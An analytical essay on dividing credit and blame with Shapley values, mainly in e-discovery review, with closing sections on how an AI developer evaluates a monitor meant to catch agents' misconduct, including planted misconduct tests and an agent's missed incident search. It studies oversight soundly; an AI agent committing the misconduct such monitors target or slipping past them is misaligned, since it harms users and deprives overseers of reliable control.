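If researchers have tested every combination of parts, they can divide the credit by calculation. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 experiment makes this possible for the training protocol and the seed set. The table shows how many thousands of documents people had to read to reach 75% recall:

| Protocol | Seed set | Matter 201 | Matter 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
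| Passive learning | Random | 56 | 99 |
| Passive learning | Keyword search | 36 | 26 |
| CAL | Random | 6 | 637 |
| CAL | Keyword search | 6 | 6 |

On Matter 201, changing both the protocol and the seed set cut the reading from 56,000 documents to 6,000, a saving of 50,000. If the team changes the protocol first, the protocol saves all 50,000 and the keyword search saves none. If it changes the seed set first, the keyword search saves 20,000 and the protocol saves 30,000. The credit each part gets depends on the order of the changes, and neither order is more correct.

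The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, is the average over every possible order. If C is the amount of reading, the protocol's share is:

½ × [C(passive, random) − C(CAL, random) + C(passive, keyword) − C(CAL, keyword)]

On Matter 201, this is ½ × [(56 − 6) + (36 − 6)] = 40. The seed set gets credit for the other 10. The shares always add up to the total saving, and a part that never changes the saving gets no credit.

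The same calculation for Matter 203 gives a strange result:

| Order of changes | Protocol, Matter 201 | Seed set, Matter 201 | Protocol, Matter 203 | Seed set, Matter 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol first | 50 | 0 | −538 | 631 |
| Seed set first | 30 | 20 | 20 | 73 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 10 | −259 | 352 |

The total saving on Matter 203 was 93,000 documents, of which the seed set's share is 352,000 and the protocol's is minus 259,000. The best combination in the table uses CAL, although someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the team should drop it. Switching to CAL saves 20,000 documents for a team with a keyword seed set but adds 538,000 to the review for a team with that random seed set, and the protocol's share is the average of these two effects, which no team would face.

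Shares of the credit lose their meaning when the effect of one part depends heavily on another. It is then more useful to report the four original figures, or to say that CAL works very well on this matter as long as the seed set contains enough responsive documents.

The shares of credit also depend heavily on the random seed set and on how savings are measured. If a luckier seed set had let CAL finish Matter 203 after 7,000 documents instead of 637,000, the protocol would get credit for saving 56,000 documents and the seed set for 37,000, reversing which one gets more. If every halving of the reading counts equally, however many documents it saves, the protocol's share on Matter 201 rises from 80% to 90%.

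The figures for passive learning also use the training size that turned out to be best. On Matter 201, a team that trained on random samples and stopped at 8,000 documents would have had to read 164,000 in all. Switching to CAL would have reduced that team's reading by 158,000 documents, compared with 50,000 at the best training size. Cormack and Grossman give no comparable figures for passive learning with a keyword seed set, so nobody can recalculate the shares for a team without hindsight.

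The classifier gets no credit in this calculation only because it was the same in every run. If each of a review's eight layers had just two options, researchers would have to test 256 combinations and average over 40,320 orders.

### What a fair comparison needs

Vendors usually test their own product with their own experts. Suppose vendor A reports 90% recall and vendor B 80%, on the same documents. An independent tester then has each vendor's team use both products:

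| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's team | 90% | 88% |
| Vendor B's team | 81% | 80% |

The product accounts for only one or two of the ten points, and the team accounts for the rest. A customer who bought product A and used its own staff might see little benefit. In a real test, each team would need a new but comparable set of documents for each product, or the teams would need to use the products in different orders, as the Irish barristers did.

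A tester can also keep the product the same and change the person who trains it. According to the proceedings of TREC 2011, a team from Melbourne did this by training the same kind of classifier on the official judgments for some runs and on the judgments of a team member with e-discovery experience for others.

People should do the same amount of work in each condition. In a contest described on LexBlog, an audience tried to beat technology-assisted review with keyword searches. The organisers compared recall for equal amounts of reading by checking the top 3,000 results of each search, and the audience lost. The rules for the final decision also have to match. Redgrave's main comparison failed because contract reviewers could overrule one tool but not the other.

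A product's average performance can hide differences between teams that matter to a buyer. Suppose one product averages 85% recall but ranges from 60% to 95% across teams, while another averages 82% and ranges from 78% to 86%. A company with inexperienced staff would be safer with the second, despite its lower average.

A published result should name the whole configuration. In its 2015 report on TREC, e-Discovery Team named its software, Kroll Ontrack's EDR, separately from its search method, and said the rules of the exercise had prevented it from using its standard eight-step workflow. Readers can therefore tell that the scores reflect neither the software alone nor the team's usual workflow.

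### When a developer credits its monitor

Suppose an AI developer reports that its monitoring model catches 90% of misconduct and that its agents have caused no serious harm in a year, and concludes that the monitor makes the deployment safe.

The 90% probably comes from a test of the monitor alone. To test the whole system, the developer could plant 60 cases of misconduct in realistic work and let its staff respond as usual. The monitor might flag 54 of them (90%), while the staff stop only 41 in time to prevent harm. An honest report would then read: "This version of the monitor, with this prompt and alert threshold and four trained reviewers, stopped 41 of 60 planted cases in time." That is 68% for the kinds of misconduct planted, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 79%.

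The year without harm is even weaker evidence for the monitor, because the agents may have been unable or disinclined to do serious damage. Limited capabilities were METR's main reason for agreeing that Anthropic's risk was low. If weak agents and a good monitor would each have been enough to prevent harm, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. But weak agents would also have done no harm under a useless monitor. The difference between the two monitors would appear only when the developer deployed more capable agents, and the half share would not indicate how well the monitor worked on them.

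A developer can get better evidence by testing the parts separately, away from real customers. It could run its most capable agents on the same tasks with and without the monitor, and have several groups of staff respond to the same alerts. If the groups get very different results, the developer should not credit the monitor with the best group's score.

### Who is to blame for a miss

In a US lawsuit, a senior lawyer has to certify the response to the court, so TREC gave the senior lawyer in its exercises the final say on what was responsive. Cormack and Grossman warn that stopping the training too early could lead to low recall and undermine this certification. The lawyer may therefore have to answer for an operator's decision to stop, perhaps made by accepting a product's default setting.

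The signature determines who answers to the court, but not what caused the miss. Suppose the software gives a crucial email a score of 0.4 and the operator has told it to discard everything below 0.5. Better software might have scored the email at 0.6, and a more careful operator might have set the cut-off at 0.3. Either change would have kept the email, so the vendor and the operator can each correctly blame the other.

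Now suppose the reviewers were so hurried that they would have rejected the email even if they had seen it. The software vendor and the reviewers can each truthfully say that doing their own job better would not have saved it. The Shapley value splits the blame equally between them, but the split doesn't show whether either acted unreasonably.

It is fairer to assign blame according to what each party controlled and could have known. The vendor should answer for false claims about performance and for behaviour it didn't disclose, such as filling part of the reading queue with random documents. The operator should answer for the settings it could see and change, and the person who signs should answer for whether anyone checked the result properly. Because the law requires a reasonable inquiry, a lawyer who commissioned a sound validation sample may have done nothing wrong even if the review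 missed an important email. A lawyer who checked nothing has been careless regardless of what the review found.

Assigning credit or blame requires evidence of how the review went. Neale objected to MSL's protocol because, without a sound way to validate the results, neither side nor the court would know whether the review had met an acceptable standard. They would also have had little basis for blaming anyone if it hadn't.

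An AI developer often supplies the monitor, operates it and signs the safety report. When Anthropic's search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts, the fault lay in the AI agent's search or the hurried decision to trust it, not in the monitor. The distinction matters inside the company because the two problems need different fixes. It matters less to outsiders, since Anthropic built the agent, chose to rely on it and published the result. A company that buys its monitor from someone else has more questions of responsibility to settle, and can settle them most easily in the contract, before anything goes wrong.
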